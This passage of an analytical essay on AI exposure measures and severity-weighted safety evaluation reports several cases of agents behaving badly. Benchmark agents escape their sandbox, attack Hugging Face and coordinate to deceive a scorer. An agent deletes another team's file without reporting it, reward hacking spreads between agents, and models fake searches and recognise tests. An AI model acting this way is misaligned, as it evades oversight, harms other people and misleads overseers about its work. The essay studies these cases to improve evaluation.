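The choice of exposure score made little difference to the decline in employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, including Felten and colleagues' index and the Copilot score, and employment in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% with each. The decline therefore looks robust, but its cause is less certain. One of the alternatives is a 2018 score of suitability for machine learning, and in Bick and colleagues' survey a score of that kind explained almost none of the variation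 in who uses generative AI. If the decline is much the same with a score that barely predicts AI use, something else these occupations share may be reducing the hiring of young people.

Education is one possible explanation for the difference between the most and least exposed groups. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the difference shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points when the regression includes the share of workers with degrees. In the sample that starts in 2021, it shrinks from 19 to 6 points and is no longer significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from formal education, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't show which interpretation is right.

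Early in the pandemic, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones, and since mid-2020 they have lost about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after the gap had returned to its old level in late 2022. A return to normal wouldn't explain this further decline, which continued for more than three years. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result.

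The decline may not be as large nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only two points, and not statistically significant, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows young workers doing better in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 data may account for some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

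Evidence from earlier AI also suggests that an exposed occupation need not shrink overall. Using data that end in 2023, Hampole and colleagues estimate that exposure accounted for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed. Within a firm, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed ones. But firms that adopted AI grew faster, which slightly more than offset this relative decline. Food preparation lost employment share even though AI could do little of the work, because restaurants and similar employers were less likely to adopt AI and so grew more slowly. No weighting of tasks within an occupation could predict that loss, because it came from differences between employers.

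### The measures applied to call centres

Call centres are a test case where employment has already fallen. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the US, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The consultancy that wrote the article suspects the true decline is larger.

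| Measure | Result for customer service representatives |
|---|---|
| β, with core tasks counting double | 83%, 12th most exposed |
| β, weighted by time | 78%, outside the top 25 |
| Observed exposure | 2nd most exposed |

Observed exposure does best on rank alone. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the job's high rank to the growing amount of customer service work in Anthropic's API traffic, which reflects what businesses automate more closely than chat does. The job and several clerical ones drop out of the top 25 under Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' time weights.

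These results don't show that time is a bad weight. The time-weighted score is only five points lower than the original, and a job in which AI could speed up 78% of working time is still very exposed. The job lost its place mainly because other jobs' scores rose, as happened with some of the clerical jobs. Observed exposure also weights tasks by time, though with different estimates. It also includes evidence that companies are already automating the work, which probably explains the job's high rank on that measure better than the choice of time weights does.

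Yin and Ogut's correction also puts customer service at the top of the list, because it is a large occupation that is rare in platform conversations. They report that it rises 145 places. It can't have risen that far from Anthropic's published ranking, where it is already second, so they must have started from a different version of the score. The upward move is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret.

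A fall of a few per cent is also small beside normal turnover in the industry. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that turnover at US call centres is between 30% and 45% a year, and expects employers to fill more than 750,000 vacancies annually to replace people who leave. An employer can therefore cut staff considerably without layoffs by leaving some posts empty. Young workers' employment in the ADP data has declined in the same way.

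AI might even increase employment in some countries' call centres. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language barriers fall. If translation and accent software let an agent in Manila serve more customers abroad, it could reduce jobs in the US and add them in the Philippines. Exposure scores describe only tasks, so they don't show which countries will do the remaining work.

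One occupation isn't enough to show which measure is best, especially one chosen because its employment fell. A measure that rated every office job as highly exposed would also pass this test. A fairer comparison would include exposed occupations that grew and check whether employment later falls in the analytical jobs that time weighting ranks as more exposed.

### Where hard tests fit

No published study seems to have compared scores on tests that are hard for humans, such as FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, with exposure ratings, logs and surveys as predictors of AI adoption or employment. The closest is *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026), which found that exposure measures based on AI benchmarks predicted adoption by Danish firms better than measures based on patents or focused on language models.

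That is some support for using test results, but not for using hard tests in particular. A benchmark-based exposure measure links AI's performance in various areas to the requirements of different jobs, and the tests behind it needn't be hard for people. The Danish surveys also cover several kinds of AI, including machine learning in general, so a measure designed for language models was less likely to predict the adoption of the other kinds.

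A hard test can't be included in the comparison directly, because it gives each model one score, while a measure of exposure gives each occupation one. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath's top tier is the same for call-centre agents and nurses, so it can't predict which occupation will lose jobs next year. Researchers could link the mathematics to occupations that require mathematical ability, but the result might mostly separate desk work from manual work, which is Rai's objection to existing scores. They could also check whether adoption rises after test scores do, but a correlation would be hard to interpret because almost every measure of AI has risen since 2022.

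Frequency-weighted benchmarks haven't been tested this way either. The employment studies rely on ratings and logs, and don't include how often AI succeeds at a task when someone checks the work. For a direct comparison, researchers could run each new generation of models on tasks from perhaps 100 occupations. For each occupation, they would calculate one success rate weighted by the time workers spend on each task and another for the tasks that people find hardest. They could then see which better predicts changes in adoption and hiring over the following year.

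## Rare tasks and severe harm

A task that hardly anyone does has little direct effect on employment, which depends on what AI does across large numbers of jobs. It can still matter a great deal for risk, because one use of an AI system could do more damage than years of ordinary mistakes.

### Expected harm

A simple way to compare risks is to estimate the average harm that each kind of use causes:

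expected harm = Σ n(t) × r(t) × s(t)

Here n(t) is how often use t occurs, r(t) is the share of occurrences that end in a harmful failure or a successful misuse, and s(t) is the severity of one such event. Weighting by frequency accounts for n(t) but leaves out s(t), which corresponds to the value of a success in the earlier office example.

The table gives invented yearly figures for one AI system.

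| Use | Requests | Harmful share | Cost of one harmful event | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 | $1 million |
| Answering medical questions | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $5 million |
| Attacking critical networks | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 million |

Attacks make up only 0.0001% of the requests but 94% of the expected harm, while emails make up 99% of the requests and 1% of the harm. A frequency-weighted score would therefore hardly change if a new model made attacks ten times as likely to succeed. But attacks' share of the harm depends on their harmful share, which is the hardest number in the table to measure. If the harmful share were one in a million, attacks would cost only $1 million, and medical questions would cause the most harm.

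The formula also treats a guaranteed loss of $100 million the same as a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. A government could reasonably worry more about the second, since a society can absorb many small losses more easily than one catastrophe.

A better model usually makes fewer accidental errors, but misuse does harm when the model succeeds. Greater ability therefore raises r for misuse unless the safeguards improve too. A benchmark that averaged hacking tasks with emails would count skill at hacking as an improvement, so evaluators need to report dangerous abilities separately.

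### What a random sample misses

Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with an attack. A random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of containing none. Evaluators would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% of these attack requests end in harm, evaluators would have to sample ten million requests, on average, to see one harmful case.

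A test that finds no failures also doesn't rule out many failures in deployment. When a random sample of n requests contains no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. A system with no failures in 10,000 test requests could therefore fail 300,000 times in a billion. A failure that happens once in a million requests has a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of that size, but it would happen about 1,000 times in a billion requests.

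Evaluators can reduce the problem by sampling rare uses on purpose and correcting the weights afterwards, as pollsters do with small groups. If 0.1% of requests concern computer security, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them. Evaluators could instead draw 5,000 security requests and 5,000 others, then calculate the overall failure rate as

0.001 × rate on security requests + 0.999 × rate on other requests

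This gives a much better estimate for security requests, but it works only for uses that already occur and that somebody has thought to look for.

### Abilities that almost nobody uses

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. They don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

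Hardly anyone asks an AI system to look for flaws in encryption, so weighting tasks by usage logs or estimated working time would give this one almost no weight. But the potential harm doesn't depend on how many people ask, because a single attacker could use the same flaw against every system that relies on the affected algorithm. How widely the algorithm is used affects the severity of an attack, not how often people ask AI to carry one out.

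Anthropic and OpenAI test cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two smaller results in July. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

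These findings strongly support testing dangerous abilities directly. They offer weaker support for general tests of hard mathematics, because FrontierMath's top level was already saturated and couldn't show whether the next model would break a cipher. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much the researchers contributed or which test scores would have predicted the discovery.

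A rare use may also become common once AI makes it easy. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that AI was making sophisticated hacking skills cheaper and more accessible to attackers. The companies expected organisations to have only months to prepare. If one person can now carry out an attack that used to need a team of specialists, the number of attempts last year is a poor predictor of how many there will be next year.

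Other harmful behaviour never appears in customers' traffic. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark in July escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. No customer had requested any of this, so its weight would have been zero in an evaluation weighted by customers' requests.

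### AI research

AI research employs few people but could speed up progress in many other fields. Suppose 20,000 people do advanced AI research in a country with 160 million workers. Weighting by employment would give their work 0.0125% of the total score. But if AI doubled the speed of that research, everyone else would have two years instead of four to prepare for the same advances, including those in hacking and office automation.

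Bottlenecks could make the speed-up much smaller than you would expect from AI's performance on research tasks. If researchers spend 40% of a project waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 40% + 6% = 46% of the original time, which is about 2.2 times as fast.

Hard problems are also only part of the job. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz calls this a "nightmare combination" as AI companies get closer to automating their own research. A test made up only of hard, well-defined problems would show Astra's problem-solving ability but not its trouble understanding users.

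A better test would include AI research because of its possible consequences, then sample tasks according to how researchers spend their time. This work is rare in the economy but common inside an AI company, so frequency weighting is still useful once designers have chosen an occupation to test.

### How safety frameworks choose what to test

AI companies' safety frameworks start with a severe harm and work backwards to the abilities that someone, or the AI itself, would need to cause it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets "critical capability levels" at the minimum ability each would require.

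OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, tracks a risk if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the harm to happen.
- OpenAI can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The risk is new compared with what was possible in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

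OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of capability, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. How often users ask for something was not one of the criteria for choosing them. A model reaches the "high" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones.

These thresholds affect what a company releases. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company planned a broad release but initially limited the most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. An average score would have been little help with that decision, because being good at emails doesn't make a model's hacking less dangerous.

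Evaluators also have to test whether safeguards prevent people from using a dangerous ability. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, measures how often attempts to get help with biological weapons bypass a model's safeguards. The rate is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

An attacker can keep trying, however. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would have a 51% chance of getting past a safeguard that fails 2.9% of the time (1 − 0.971²⁴). Repeated attempts by one person probably aren't independent, and someone who gets an answer would still have much more to do to build a weapon. Still, the number of times a determined attacker can try matters more here than the share of all requests that are attacks.

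The frameworks cover only anticipated dangers. OpenAI's also requires that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes many harms that build up slowly across many users.

### Harm from common use

In May 2026, 65% of US adults said they had used a language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. These are people's own impressions, but with so many users, even fairly mild harm could add up.

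False answers are one example. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining, counting only the factual questions it doesn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all answers are false. Suppose Model A answers 70% of questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the rest, while Model B answers 60% correctly and gives false answers to 10% of the rest. Model A gives false answers to about 18% of all questions and Model B to 4%, but a test that counts only correct answers would rank Model A higher. GPT-6.2 Astra came second for factual accuracy despite its 59% hallucination rate.

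Agents also cheat on tasks that people assign them. Gray Swan's test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

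Gray Swan repeats each version of a scenario only five times, so the cheating rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios are ordinary tasks, but they may offer more chances to cheat than a typical day's work. Mowshowitz warns that users have to watch GPT-6.2 Astra for cheating, despite its low rate, so a good result on 25 scenarios may not hold in everyday use.

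Testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that they copied one another's cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A company with thousands of agents could therefore have many failures at once, even if each agent rarely cheats alone.

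Most failures that users report do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated 41% of them as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe. If negligible incidents did no harm, and each level above minor did ten times as much harm as the one below, the severe incidents would account for 62% of the total harm. Nobody has verified the reports, though, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance.

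Some common uses don't belong to any job. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this doesn't show that AI made them lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI friend. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

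A benchmark weighted by human work would give companionship no weight. One weighted by AI use would include it but could still miss the harm if it graded one reply at a time, because every reply could be kind and sensible while the user gradually spent less time with other people. Researchers would have to follow users for months to detect that.

### Tests drawn from real traffic

For harms that do show up in a single reply, evaluators can test a new model on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they developed at OpenAI:

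1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use other models to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare it with the prediction.

Because the sample is random, a simple average of the results already weights tasks by how often they occur. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving users about tool use.

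When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where Williams and colleagues could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, while predictions from the challenging prompts were right 54% of the time. Those prompts had caused earlier models to misbehave, so this is good evidence that a set of difficult cases can be a poor guide to how often ordinary users will have problems.

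The simulation method didn't clearly beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the simpler forecast in 11 of 20 categories. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, so it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the real product.

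Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At that measured rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a billion replies would include about 352,000 cases of calculator hacking. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from one model and excludes business and API traffic. A large number of failures doesn't necessarily mean a large harm. Most of these cases are likely to do little harm, and if each one cost its user a cent, the total would be about $3,500.

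Another advantage of real conversations is that models find them harder to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it classed 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, traditional tests will understate how often it misbehaves in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison by counting how often a model mentions being tested, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

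Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites, and an untested model could cause the damage that evaluators want to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had the original transcript, the code and examples of past responses, a judging model picked the real run from a pair no better than chance. When the imitating model had less information, the imitations were easy to spot.

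Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Replaying WildChat, an older public collection of chats, gave an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That could be good enough to find common problems, but not rare ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

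### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues try to estimate the risk of such failures from a much smaller sample. They measure how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer if someone sends it repeatedly. A request can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if every answer in the test was safe.

They then look at how the highest of these chances grows with the number of requests. Let Q(n) be the chance that only one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that, in the extreme part of the distribution,

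−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. In practice, this means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose a test of 1,000 requests shows that the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity, it will be 2.25 for the riskiest request in 10,000, a chance of about 1 in 180, and about 1.7 for the riskiest in 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 50. A developer could therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 requests to include one that produces a harmful answer about 2% of the time, although no request in the test was nearly that dangerous.

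Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is much more informative than a test that found no failures.

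Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the chance that it would produce usable instructions. The forecasts also extended to at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and real deployments are far larger than that. The method assumes that later requests resemble the ones in the test, but attackers change their approach when it fails. The method can help estimate r for a known kind of misuse, but evaluators still have to find out how many people will attempt it and how much damage a success would do.

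### Capability and reach in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could have a significant impact because of their reach or their effects on, for example, public health and security. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations of computation.

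The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Act's Annex XIII lists criteria for this decision:

| Capability | Reach |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, training data and computing | Registered business users in the EU |
| Types of input and output, such as text and images | Registered end users |
| Benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools | |

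The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The training threshold applies regardless of how many users a model has, which makes sense for dangers like the cryptographic weaknesses.

The number of users is a much cruder measure than frequency weighting, because 10,000 companies that use a model to correct spelling count the same as 10,000 that use it to decide who gets a loan. The criteria also don't specify how to combine reach with capability, so the Commission would still have to judge how often people use a model for each purpose, how often it fails, and how much harm a failure does.
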